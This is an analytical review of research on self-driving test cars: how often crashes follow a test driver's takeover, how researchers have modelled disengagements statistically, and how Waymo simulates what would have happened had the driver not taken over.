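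Precaution is the most common cause of these disengagements, even though a driver who takes over early should have the best chance of avoiding a crash. Some of these drivers may have recognised a real danger but reacted too late. Others may have braked unnecessarily and surprised the driver behind. In the most common sequence with a disengagement, which occurs six times, the test car slows, the system disengages, and another road user hits the car. That sequence could fit either explanation, or a third, in which the other driver wasn't paying attention and would have hit the car anyway.

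### Other counts from California

Alambeigi and colleagues studied many of the same reports but used a computer to look for patterns. They started with 167 collision reports from October 2014 to June 2019 and removed crashes in which a person had been driving throughout. That left 96 crashes in which the system was driving at impact and 18 that happened during a change from automated to manual control.

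They then used topic modelling, which looks for groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts. The researchers choose the number of groups, and the program works out which words belong to each group and how strongly each narrative is associated with it. Before running the program, they removed common English words, company names, street names and words that appear in almost every report, such as "autonomous" and "vehicle". Their measures of fit pointed to two, five, ten or 13 groups. They chose five because two groups gave little information and the larger numbers produced several groups with the same leading word.

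One of the five groups, which the researchers called driver-initiated transitions, has "took", "manual" and "control" among its ten strongest words. It includes 94% of the 18 takeover crashes. The other four groups cover sideswipes by vehicles overtaking on the left, rear-end collisions at intersections with and without a turn lane, and crashes involving oncoming traffic. Several takeover crashes also belong to the sideswipe group, as one would expect if drivers swerve, or if they take over when another vehicle passes too closely.

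By Alambeigi and colleagues' own counts, 18 of the 114 crashes, or 16%, involved a takeover, although they write that transitions now account for nearly 30% of the database, up from about 20% in earlier work. The higher figure may be the share of crashes in one group with similarly worded narratives. They report that 17 of the 18 takeover crashes belong to this group and make up half of it, so the group has about 34 crashes, which is 30% of 114. The other half of the group did not involve a takeover.

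Even the 16% is hard to reconcile with the 24% from Song and colleagues, whose sample runs six months longer and has 54 more crashes in total and 23 more that followed a disengagement. If the two teams had classified the earlier crashes in the same way, 43% of the crashes in the second half of 2019 would have followed a disengagement. Takeovers may have become that common, but more likely the teams classified crashes differently. Alambeigi and colleagues relied on the driving-mode box to identify crashes in automated mode, so they may have counted a crash as automated even when the narrative mentioned a takeover.

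For later years, Chen and Shladover started with 305 crashes reported to the California DMV between December 2019 and November 2022. They kept those in San Francisco in which a supervised system was driving at impact or had disengaged immediately before it. They used software to read the scanned forms, checked the results by hand, and identified the takeovers from the narratives. Of the 145 crashes they kept, 26 (18%) came after a disengagement. This is lower than Song and colleagues' 24%, but with samples of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

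Chen and Shladover count all 26 as crashes of the automated system because they consider the technology the underlying cause. This rule is sensible for calculating a crash rate, because otherwise a company could lower its rate by having drivers take over just before impact. But it goes too far as a claim about causes, since it would attribute to the system a crash in which the driver braked for no reason and one in which a speeding motorist would have hit the car regardless.

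### Federal reports from 2021 to 2025

Espeland and Wiacek of NHTSA have since presented results from a much larger set of crashes, the same 1,493 from July 2021 to June 2025, all within the federal order's 30-second window. Light vehicles accounted for 1,437 of them, and the rest involved heavy vehicles, shuttles and a few Level 3 prototypes. Analysts read the narratives and coded fields, classified each crash by type, and recorded whether a test driver was aboard and whether the system was engaged at impact.

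Among light vehicles, crashes after an intentional disengagement fell from 28% of the total in the second half of 2021 to 3% in the first half of 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that takeovers improved, because the total includes driverless cars, which have no test driver to take over, and their share of the crashes rose from 5% to 89%. The last two rows of the table exclude driverless crashes, using figures calculated from NHTSA's percentages.

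| Light-vehicle crashes | 2021 (Jul–Dec) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (Jan–Jun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 65 | 148 | 295 | 495 | 434 |
| No test driver | 5% | 14% | 70% | 84% | 89% |
| Test driver, system engaged at impact | 57% | 66% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Test driver, system intentionally disengaged | 28% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| Test driver, system not engaged | 11% | 8% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
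| Intentional disengagements as a share of crashes with a test driver | 29% | 15% | 21% | 25% | 30% |
| Approximate number of crashes after an intentional disengagement | 18 | 19 | 18 | 20 | 13 |

Among crashes with a test driver aboard, the share that followed an intentional disengagement dipped in 2022 but ended the period about where it began. The yearly number of such crashes hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while the number of driverless crashes rose from about 20 to more than 400. The fall from 28% to 3% therefore reflects the growth of driverless operation and doesn't show whether test drivers got better at taking over.

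The apparent rise since 2022 isn't strong evidence that they got worse either. NHTSA published whole percentages, and rounding matters when the figure is only 3%, so the recalculated 30% for 2025 could be anything from 26% to 33%. There were also few enough crashes that chance could explain the differences between years. Over the whole period, about 22% of the 404 crashes with a test driver followed an intentional disengagement, compared with 18% in San Francisco and the 24% that Song and colleagues found. The three samples aren't fully independent, because a crash in San Francisco in 2022 could be in both the state and the federal data. The federal time window also includes takeovers that Chen and Shladover would probably have left out, since they looked for disengagements immediately before the crash.

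Crashes in which a test driver was aboard and the system was "not engaged" are harder to interpret. The system had been active in the previous 30 seconds, or someone had tried to switch it on, so in most of these crashes automated driving must have ended before impact. Neither presentation explains how this category differs from an intentional disengagement. It might include cases in which the system shut itself off, or reports with no stated reason. Adding all these crashes to the intentional disengagements would raise the overall share from 22% to 33%.

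### Who hit whom

In most crashes involving automated vehicles, another road user hits the automated vehicle, but after a disengagement the test car is much more often the striking vehicle. The clearest example in federal data is the same-direction sideswipe, in which two vehicles travelling the same way scrape or strike each other's sides. The test car was the striking vehicle in one of 30 such crashes with a test driver aboard and the system engaged, compared with eight of 24 after an intentional disengagement. If takeovers were unrelated to which vehicle strikes the other, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

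The same pattern appears in rear-end and backing crashes. The table shows the number of these crashes in which the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle.

| Crash type | Test driver, system engaged | Test driver, system intentionally disengaged | No test driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-direction sideswipe | 1 of 30 | 8 of 24 | 8 of 242 |
| Rear-end | 0 of 156 | 6 of 21 | 6 of 262 |
| Backing | 1 of 19 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 168 |

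California's earlier crashes were similar. In Song and colleagues' sequences, the test car hit another road user or an object in nine of the 41 crashes with a disengagement, but in only one of the 127 without. When they used a clustering program to sort all the crashes into seven groups of similar sequences, one group consisted of exactly the nine disengagement crashes in which the test car did the hitting. They measured the difference between two sequences as the fewest events one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.

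Most of the other disengagements (25) were in a group of 35 crashes in which the test car typically slowed and the system then disengaged before another road user hit the car. This group had the highest share of crashes with injuries, at 20% (about seven crashes), compared with 12% in the whole sample. However, the association between group and injury was not significant across all seven groups (p = 0.47). When Song and colleagues merged the groups into two, the p-value fell to 0.08, but testing a second grouping after the first showed no significant association makes it easier to get a low p-value by chance.

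Some human drivers surely swerve or brake into crashes that the system would have avoided. The driver in September 2016 moved into an occupied lane within moments of taking over, and with slightly different timing the test car would have hit the other vehicle instead of being hit. But crashes after a takeover can have other explanations, and Espeland states that the presentation gives descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

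The most important alternative explanation is that drivers take over when things are already going badly. If the system drifts towards a truck in the next lane and the test driver grabs the wheel too late to avoid contact, NHTSA's analysts will classify the crash as an intentional disengagement with the test car striking. If the driver had done nothing, they would have classified it as system engaged. Such takeovers move the system's own mistakes from the engaged category to the disengaged one, which raises the eight in 24 and helps keep the other figure down to one in 30.

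Driverless cars offer a rough check on this explanation, since nobody is aboard to take over and crashes caused by the system's mistakes are still counted as the system's. If the explanation is right, driverless cars should be the striking vehicle more often than supervised cars whose system stayed engaged. In rear-end crashes they were, though only slightly. In sideswipes involving moving cars, the driverless car was the striking vehicle roughly 13% of the time, compared with about 4% for supervised cars with the system engaged. When stationary cars are included, both shares are 3%, but about three-quarters of the driverless cars were stopped, parked or picking up passengers, and a stationary car can be in a sideswipe only if another vehicle hits it.

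This is consistent with test drivers taking over in many of the conflicts that the system creates, but it doesn't prove it, because driverless fleets probably run more mature systems and drive in different places. The 13% is also well below the 33% found after intentional disengagements, so the drivers may have caused some of those crashes themselves.

Speed accounts for some of the difference in the other crash types. In Wiacek's data, the car was stopped at impact in 58% of crashes with a test driver and the system engaged, but in only 23% of crashes that followed an intentional disengagement. Many of the cars with the system engaged were waiting at red lights when another driver hit them, so the test driver had no reason to take over and little chance of avoiding the crash by doing so.

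Bad manual driving after a routine takeover may have caused some of the crashes. Of ten crashes in which the test car drove forward into something after an intentional disengagement, four involved a parked vehicle, compared with three of 21 when the system was engaged. That count would include any driver who takes over to park at the depot and scrapes a neighbouring car, but also any driver who takes over because the system is heading for a double-parked van but who then brakes too late.

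Finally, the federal reports leave out successful takeovers, so the table would look the same whether test drivers had prevented 100 sideswipes or none.

A detailed narrative can sometimes show which explanation applies. Tesla had asked NHTSA to keep parts of its crash data confidential (Engadget, *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*), but it released all 17 of its narratives in May 2026 (Electrek, 2026). Two describe crashes in Austin, Texas, just after a remote operator took over. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

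The takeover appears to have caused at least the July crash, because the car was not moving until a human took control. The coded fields would not have shown this. Tesla first listed a remote operator as the driver in its report on a later crash in Houston, and Electrek found that all of Tesla's other reports either left that field blank or listed an operator inside the vehicle.

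## Statistical models of disengagements with and without a crash

Crash narratives leave out the far more numerous disengagements that ended safely. To find out how disengagements with a crash differ from those without one, researchers have to include both in one model. Khattak, Fontaine and Smith (2021) did this with California's data in *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*. They distinguished three outcomes: a disengagement with a crash, a disengagement without a crash, and a crash without a disengagement.

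Sources differ on the size of their sample. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023), an article by the German vehicle-testing company DEKRA, gives 770 disengagements and 124 crashes for a University of Virginia study that is evidently this one. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety Through Chaid Modeling* (Baş Kaman and Yücel, 2025) gives 1,758 disengagements from 2014 to 2018, after filtering. The figure of 124 crashes is plausible, because all companies together reported that many from September 2014 to November 2018. But the sample includes only about 0.5% of the disengagements from that period by DEKRA's count, or about 1% by Baş Kaman and Yücel's. By DEKRA's figures, the sample has about one crash for every six disengagements, a far higher ratio than in the full reports.

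### How the nested logit model works

A logit model gives each possible outcome a score, calculated from characteristics of the event such as the road type:

V = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are the characteristics, and the model estimates the coefficients (a and the b's) separately for each outcome. In the ordinary version, an outcome's probability is its exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all outcomes.

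The ordinary logit model assumes that the outcomes share no unobserved influences, which is doubtful here. A nervous test driver takes over more often, which produces more disengagements both with and without a crash, and the reports don't record nervousness. A nested logit allows for such influences by grouping the outcomes that share them. *Gender Differences in Injury Severity Risk of Single-Vehicle Crashes in Virginia* (2019) also uses a nested logit, because different levels of injury share unobserved effects.

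With these three outcomes, a natural choice is to group the two kinds of disengagement. Let V₁ be the score for a disengagement with a crash, V₂ for a disengagement without a crash, and V₃ for a crash without a disengagement. Within the group, the probability of a crash is:

P(crash | disengagement) = exp(V₁/λ) / [exp(V₁/λ) + exp(V₂/λ)]

The probability that the event is a disengagement at all is:

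P(disengagement) = exp(λI) / [exp(λI) + exp(V₃)], where I = ln[exp(V₁/λ) + exp(V₂/λ)]

The probability of a disengagement with a crash is the probability of a disengagement multiplied by the probability of a crash given a disengagement. The nested logit model's parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The model is an ordinary logit when λ is 1, and lower values mean that the grouped outcomes share more unobserved influences.

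If λ is 0.5 and the scores are −1, 0.5 and 0, the model predicts a disengagement with a crash in 3% of events, a disengagement without a crash in 60%, and a crash without a disengagement in 37%. If a software failure adds 0.5 to V₂ and changes nothing else, the percentages become 1%, 72% and 27%. Both crash outcomes become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to 100%.

### Why the model doesn't give the risk per mile

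A fourth outcome, driving with neither a disengagement nor a crash, accounts for nearly all test driving, but companies don't file reports on it. The model therefore compares kinds of incident only with each other, and its probabilities are shares of incidents.

A model of incidents alone can make a dangerous condition look safe. Suppose 10,000 dry miles produce ten disengagements without a crash and one crash, while 10,000 wet miles produce 40 disengagements without a crash and two crashes. Rain has doubled the crash risk per mile, but the share of incidents that are crashes has fallen from 9% (1 in 11) to 5% (2 in 42). In such a model, rain would appear to favour disengagements without a crash.

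Adding the missing outcome would require a sample of uneventful driving with its road types, weather and traffic. California's mileage figures don't include those conditions, but they do allow an overall average. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020), in *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements*, counted 3,669,472 automated miles up to November 2018, which works out at one disengagement every 23 miles and one crash about every 29,600 miles. (This Khattak is Asad Khattak, while Zulqarnain Khattak led the three-outcome study.)

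### Which factors raise each outcome

According to the abstract of *Exploratory Investigation of Disengagements and Crashes in Autonomous Vehicles Under Mixed Traffic*, problems in the driving system, such as software failures, and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. DEKRA adds that factors in the driver's decision-making made a disengagement with a crash more likely.

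The result for other road users may be consistent with the large share of disengagements before crashes that Song and colleagues attributed to reckless road users, despite the apparent conflict, because the nested logit also compares disengagements with crashes in which nobody took over. Other road users could raise the chance that a disengagement ends in a crash and still appear more often in safe disengagements than in the average incident.

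Some of these results may also come from how researchers code causes. A disengagement report gives a reason for the disengagement, but a crash without a disengagement has no such reason. If researchers enter "no software failure" for those crashes, software failures will seem to make disengagement more likely, whatever their actual role in the crashes.

*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows how the source of a variable can create a misleading difference between groups of crashes. It analysed 180 crashes in San Francisco from reports filed between May 2018 and March 2021. In 96 of these, the system was driving at impact or until a takeover shortly beforehand, and in the other 84 a person had been driving for some time. The paper's table lists lane changes in 32 of the 96 and deceleration in 20, but neither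 in any of the 84. Some of those 84 human drivers probably did slow down or change lanes, but the researchers took these variables from descriptions of disengagements, which the 84 crashes didn't have. If Khattak and colleagues coded causes in a similar way, their result for software failures is partly circular.

The result for driver decisions agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that precaution was the most common reason for a disengagement before a crash. This result doesn't necessarily mean the drivers decided badly. A driver who brakes because a van has cut in has also made a decision, perhaps the best one available, and may still crash because there was so little time.

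### What the "8% decrease" refers to

According to the abstract, vehicles disengaged less often as the technology matured, and "marginal effects revealed an 8% decrease." In context, this figure describes the change in disengagements over time, not a reduction in crashes or a benefit of taking over control.

A marginal effect is the change in an outcome's predicted probability when one factor changes and the others stay the same. The 8% could mean eight percentage points or 8% of the original probability, and its importance depends on how large a change in maturity it reflects, such as a month or a year. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha, 2025) cites a review by Guo and Zhang in which disengagements caused by hardware and software discrepancies fell by 8%. This may be the same figure, applied only to disengagements with those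 causes.

If the 8% comes from the three-outcome model, it is again a change in the share of incidents. Fewer disengagements would by themselves increase the share that are crashes without a disengagement. This could happen as a fleet matures, if test drivers took over less often per mile while other motorists hit the cars as often as before.

The make-up of the sample also affects the size of the marginal effects. In a simple logit with two outcomes, the marginal effect is the coefficient multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the outcome's probability. By DEKRA's figures, disengagements make up about 86% of the sample, so p(1 − p) is 0.12. In the full reports they make up 99.9% of incidents, and p(1 − p) is about 0.0008, so the same coefficient would give a marginal effect about 150 times smaller. The nested model is more complicated, but its marginal effects also depend on how common each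 outcome is.

### Endogeneity and the switching-regime model

Even with complete data, comparing crash rates with and without a takeover would be misleading, because the danger that prompts a takeover also makes a crash more likely. Statisticians call this endogeneity. In the hypothetical example below, taking over reduces the risk of a crash in a dangerous situation from 20% to 10%, and calm situations never lead to a crash.

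| | Takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 80, with 8 crashes | 20, with 4 crashes |
| Calm situations | 50, with no crashes | 950, with no crashes |
| Overall crash rate | 6.2% | 0.4% |

Takeovers look about 15 times as dangerous as leaving the system in control, although they prevented eight crashes. Grandhi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found an association between disengagements and crash risk. Such an association could exist even if every takeover helped.

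Grandhi and colleagues' own model has a similar problem. They studied a low-speed automated shuttle on a 2.2-mile campus route in North Carolina and found that its speed was about 55% lower during disengagements, after allowing for road layout, weather, time and intermediate stops. Some of that difference probably reflects whatever prompted the disengagement, since a pedestrian in the way can slow a shuttle whether or not the operator takes over.

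An ordinary regression can adjust for dangers that appear in the reports, such as darkness. It can't adjust for those that don't, such as a driver noticing that a cyclist looks unsteady. An endogenous switching-regime model tries to correct for these unrecorded dangers by using one equation for the takeover and separate equations for what happens with and without it. In its standard form:

- Takeover: T = γZ + u, and the driver takes over if T is above zero.
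- Crash risk with a takeover: C₁ = β₁X + e₁
- Crash risk without a takeover: C₀ = β₀X + e₀

Z and X are recorded characteristics, γ and the β's are coefficients, and u, e₁ and e₀ stand for everything missing from the reports. The model estimates the three equations together, including the correlations between u and the other two error terms. If the unsteady cyclist makes both a takeover and a crash more likely, u and e₁ will tend to be high together. Allowing for that correlation lets the model separate the effect of the takeover from the effect of the danger, and then estimate what the crash risk would have been for the same events without the takeover.

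For this to work well, Z should include a variable that affects whether the driver takes over but has no other connection with crashes. Ideally, a company would instruct a randomly chosen group of its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. Existing differences in instructions between companies are a poor substitute, since a company with a less reliable system may also give stricter instructions. Without such a variable, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the distribution of the error terms, usually that they are jointly normal.

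Khattak and colleagues used switching-regime models to account for endogeneity, but the data lack a fourth outcome, in which nobody took over and no crash occurred. This limits what the models can estimate. Every event without a disengagement is a crash, so the data contain no information on how often the system avoids a crash when nobody takes over, and a correlation between error terms can't replace that information. Defining the regimes by crashes doesn't help, because every event without a crash is a disengagement. The models may still reveal differences between crashes with and without a disengagement. To estimate whether taking over made a crash less likely, researchers would also need cases of the fourth outcome.

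### Whether disengagements are part of safe performance

Khattak and colleagues concluded that disengagements are part of autonomous vehicles' safe performance. The counts alone show that this is true in one sense, because almost all disengagements end without a crash. It is also plausible that many drivers caught a software failure before it could do harm. But the model's result doesn't establish this, because it would be the same if the failures had been harmless and the cars would have slowed to a stop by themselves.

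In *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances of Automated Vehicles*, Boggs (2019) treats disengagements as near-miss crashes, reasoning that the operator makes a crash less likely by taking control. That is too broad for California's data, which include harmless faults and precautionary disengagements that few people would call near misses.

Khattak and colleagues also suggested that vehicles may need to issue disengagement alerts to avoid certain failures. An alert could help if the system detects its own fault before the driver does. It would help less when the system makes an error without detecting it, or when another car cuts in and the driver sees it first. In Ren and colleagues' San Francisco data, test drivers started 35 of the 36 disengagements before crashes and the system started one. Earlier alerts might have helped some of those 35 drivers, but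 only if the system had detected the danger before they did.

### Models of who starts a disengagement

Boggs and colleagues instead modelled whether the human or the system started the disengagement. They used a two-outcome logit model with random parameters, which let a factor's effect vary from one observation to another. Humans started more disengagements than systems did, which suggests that Song and colleagues, not Khan and colleagues, reversed the human and system shares from the Boggs study.

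When systems started a disengagement, the cause was usually a planning error or a hardware or software discrepancy. Disengagements were also more likely to be system-initiated on streets and roads than on high-speed roads. Ward reports the opposite, that systems are less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, and concludes that city driving poses fewer unforeseen challenges. Even with the direction corrected, the result wouldn't show which kind of road poses more unforeseen challenges, because the model covers only disengagements that have already happened and doesn't estimate how many occur per mile on each kind of road.

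Boggs and colleagues found that a disengagement was more likely to be system-initiated when the system was more mature. An analysis of the 2014–2019 reports described by DEKRA seems to show the opposite: system-initiated disengagements fell as companies gained experience, while manual ones rose slightly. Differences between companies could explain some of this discrepancy. Baş Kaman and Yücel's figures show that the system started 51% of Waymo's reported disengagements in 2021, 3% in 2022 and 10% in 2023, while several other companies reported no system-initiated disengagements in those years. These shifts could reflect changes in design or reporting as well as maturity.

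Across all companies from 2021 to 2023, systems initiated 14% of reported disengagements. If system-initiated disengagements were as likely as others to precede a crash, about five of the 36 pre-crash disengagements in Ren and colleagues' study would have been system-initiated, but only one was. Perhaps systems tend to hand over control in calmer conditions. However, the two sets of data cover different companies and years, and a collision report may mention the driver's braking but omit a warning that came just before it.

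### Regressions on crashes alone

Ren and colleagues used a logit model to study which crashes were rear-end collisions and which caused injuries. The model grouped vehicles by company and model year and allowed for differences between the groups, though one company, GM Cruise, accounted for 79 of the 96 crashes in automated mode.

In those 96 crashes, a disengagement was associated with 14% lower odds of a rear-end collision (odds ratio 0.86, reported 95% interval 0.75 to 0.99). About 59% of the crashes were rear-end collisions, and applying the odds ratio would lower that share only to about 56%. The evidence is also weaker than the reported interval suggests, because Ren and colleagues' estimate of −0.15 and standard error of 0.14 would ordinarily give an interval of about 0.65 to 1.13, which includes 1 (no effect).

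Deceleration was associated with 49% higher odds of a rear-end collision, but the researchers recorded it only for crashes with a disengagement. Multiplying this odds ratio (1.49) by the ratio for a disengagement without deceleration (0.86) gives 1.28 for a disengagement with deceleration. A takeover in which the car slowed may therefore have raised the chance that the crash was a rear-end collision, as one would expect if drivers behind were slow to react.

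The general direction does match the larger federal dataset, where rear-end collisions far outnumbered same-direction sideswipes when a supervised system was engaged, but not after an intentional disengagement. Neither comparison shows that takeovers prevent rear-end collisions. If drivers sometimes swerve into the next lane when they take over, sideswipes will make up a larger share of crashes even if the number of rear-end collisions stays the same.

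Disengagement was not among the eight factors in Ren and colleagues' final model of injuries in automated mode. The data included only 22 injury crashes, so the model could easily have missed a real effect. A later version of the study, *Divergent Effects of Factors on Crash Severity*, covers only injuries.

An unusually high share of the crashes in this sample, 36 of 96 (38%), involved a disengagement. Chen and Shladover found 18% in the same city over a partly overlapping period. The share may be higher here because Ren and colleagues matched the records by date, manufacturer and vehicle type. In a large fleet of similar cars, this matching could link a crash to another car's disengagement on the same day.

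Houseal and colleagues (2022) studied disengagements before crashes in the 2017–2021 data. They combined logistic regression and decision trees with exploratory factor analysis, which groups variables that tend to occur together into a few underlying factors. By Ward's account, they found that human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and roadway failures could cause a disengagement before a crash. These categories cover most of what can go wrong on a road, and a regression on reports can show associations but not causes. Grandhi and colleagues describe the results differently, as factors that identify a crash: operator involvement, an incorrect manoeuvre decision, environmental conditions and crash severity. Severity can't help predict whether a crash will happen, because it can be determined only after a crash.

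### More data on causes, but no crashes

Baş Kaman and Yücel (December 2025) modeled 17,406 disengagements from 2021 to 2023, far more than Khattak and colleagues did, but left out crashes. They aimed to identify causes and predict whether the test driver or the system had started the disengagement. They used a decision tree called CHAID, which repeatedly splits the data by the characteristic that gives the most significant difference in a chi-square test.

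Some of the model's apparent accuracy comes from predicting a label from the text used to assign it. For the 2,470 system-initiated disengagements, the tree predicts whether the main cause was hardware, and its first split is on the term "hardware issue". Of the 1,282 entries on one side of that split, 1,280 have hardware as their main cause. The researchers derived both the term and the cause from the same free text, so the near-perfect match mainly shows that the text processing was consistent.

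The repeated wording that Khan and colleagues found in disengagement reports limits all models that use the reported causes. If a company pastes the same sentence into 500 rows, a regression that treats the rows as independent observations will underestimate the standard errors. Another year of reports from the same company may add thousands of rows but very little information about why its drivers took over.

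## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

Crash records leave out the crashes that test drivers prevent. More records wouldn't fill this gap, because nobody observed what the system would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. Counterfactual simulation, also called "what if" simulation, tries to estimate this. Engineers recreate the moment of the takeover in a simulation, let the software keep driving, and check whether the vehicle hits anything.

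### How Waymo replays a takeover

Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo simulated these events for its 2020 safety paper. Engineers give the driving software the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the test driver took over, along with the recorded sensor data. The software then steers and brakes a simulated car for the next few seconds. The simulation is more realistic than an invented scene because everything up to the takeover really happened.

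Next, a program checks whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user did in the recording. If it doesn't, the event counts as no contact. An overlap shows only a possible collision, because the other road users were reacting to a car under human control.

Replaying other vehicles' recorded movements can show a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. Suppose another car is following the test car in Schwall and colleagues' hypothetical case of a pedestrian who never meant to cross. The operator takes over and resumes speed, so the driver behind has no reason to slow down and the recording shows that car continuing at its original speed. In the replay, the software slows the test car considerably, and the following car appears to drive through it. A real driver would probably have seen the test car slowing and braked.

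When there is an overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. When events depart from what a driver would have expected, the simulated driver brakes or swerves after a response time, within the limits of what people can do. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and for different triggers, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstacle. It calibrated the models with data from real collisions and near-collisions.

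The following driver's response time can determine whether the cars collide. At 30 mph, a car covers 44 feet per second. If both cars are traveling at that speed and brake equally hard to a stop, the gap between them shrinks by 44 feet for every second the following driver takes to react. With an initial gap of 60 feet, a driver who reacts in one second stops 16 feet short of the test car, but one who takes a second and a half hits it.

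If the simulated vehicles still collide, Waymo grades the severity from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle. The scale runs from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. S1 means at least a 10% chance of at least a minor injury. The grade covers only the first impact, so it would miss a more severe later one. In police-reported crashes between vehicles on similar roads, a later impact is more severe than the first in only about 1% of cases, and 5% of fatal ones.

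### Google's 13 simulated contacts

The first public figures of this kind came from Google's disengagement report for September 2014 to November 2015. Automotive Fleet's *Google's Self-Driving Software Still Learning* (2016) reports that test drivers took over 69 times for safety, and that Google's engineers concluded 13 of those events (19%) would probably have ended in a crash. According to a passage from Google quoted in *Google releases detailed intervention rates*, the 13 included two simulated contacts with traffic cones and three caused by another driver's reckless behaviour.

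Eight of the 13 incidents occurred in about 53,000 miles in 2014 and five in about 370,000 miles in 2015. The rate fell from one every 6,600 miles to one every 74,000, too large a drop to be plausibly due to chance. Better software is the obvious explanation, though the routes or the drivers' habits may also have changed.

Google reported another 272 disengagements in which the software detected a fault and handed over control. These are much harder to replay in a simulator. One of Google's examples is a broken wire between the main and backup systems, and simulating working software doesn't show what a car with that fault would have done.

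Waymo (2016) described the same kind of simulator in its next annual report, which covered 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. Waymo did not report the number of simulated contacts, so it is unknown whether the improvement continued that year.

### Waymo's test miles in Phoenix

Schwall and colleagues' 2020 paper covers a much larger fleet, Waymo's cars in suburban Phoenix, which drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019 and 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. The researchers counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated, including trivial ones such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car. None would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulation showed no contact.

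There were 20 contacts on the road, and in 27 other events the test driver took over and only the simulated car hit something. In two of the 20, the driver took over before the contact, and the simulation showed that the impact would have been moderately worse without the takeover. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

One of the actual contacts involved a driverless car, so supervised cars had 19. If the simulations are right and the system would not have avoided any of those 19, supervised cars would have had 46 contacts without the takeovers. In that case, test drivers prevented 27 of the 46, or 59%, and made two others milder.

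The kinds of contact were very different:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Same-direction sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Other vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist running into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

A test driver can avoid a vehicle that crosses the car's path. In one event, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The test driver avoided a collision, but the simulated car braked from 44 mph to 31 mph and still hit the truck. In four other events, the test car was about to turn right when another vehicle tried to pass it on the right. The test driver took over, while the simulated car made the turn and the two vehicles collided. Being hit from behind at a light is much harder to prevent, which fits the pattern of rear-end crashes in the federal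 reports.

Waymo stresses that nearly all 47 events involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else. That matters for assigning blame, but the takeovers could still be necessary. Waymo estimates that in 27 cases, a person avoided a contact that the system would not have.

### Why 19% and under 0.1% do not conflict

Google's 19% and Waymo's figure of less than 0.1% are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Google divided its simulated contacts by the 69 takeovers that test drivers made for safety, while Waymo divided by all disengagements, which it defined broadly and most of which were routine.

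Waymo's paper doesn't give the number of disengagements, but if 29 simulated contacts are less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Google's percentage would also be smaller with the broader count. If its cars had left automated mode 13,000 times, or once every 33 miles, 13 contacts would be 0.1%. That number is plausible, since the cars switched in and out of automated mode many times a day, according to Waymo's 2016 report.

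The 19% may also be high because of how Google chose which 69 takeovers to report. If it used the simulator to help decide which were serious enough, as Khan and colleagues describe Waymo doing later, it had already removed many of the harmless ones.

Miles are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on what counts as a disengagement. Google had one simulated contact per 33,000 miles, and Waymo had one per 210,000. The roads, cars and simulators differed, so the sixfold gap is only a rough measure of progress.

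### Later figures from Waymo

Waymo has continued to use the method but has published less about the results. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, reviewed 419 simulated collisions after takeovers, drawn from road tests before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In all of them, the Waymo car was responding to someone else's surprising move. The researchers checked whether their library of test scenarios covered these events and found that it didn't cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways.

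The figure of 419 suggests that test drivers prevented far more contacts in these tests than in the 2019 data. But the paper doesn't give the miles driven, so the rates can't be compared. It also leaves out conflicts that the Waymo car started.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo considers before it releases new software. One is a predicted collision rate per million miles, which combines actual and simulated collisions. Waymo compares this rate with a benchmark for human drivers. The paper does not give the predicted rates or the targets.

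### Would the system have avoided the crash?

All these figures concern crashes that takeovers prevented. They don't answer the opposite question: in how many actual crashes after a takeover would the system have avoided the crash if the driver had left it engaged? Those are the crashes that takeovers caused. The Phoenix data answer only part of it:

| Outcome on the road after a takeover | Simulated contact | No simulated contact |
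|---|---|---|
| Contact | At least 2 | Not published |
| No contact | 27 | Nearly all disengagements |

The upper right cell is missing. Waymo's 18 actual contacts would include any crash caused by a takeover, but nothing would distinguish it from a crash in which the system was driving throughout.

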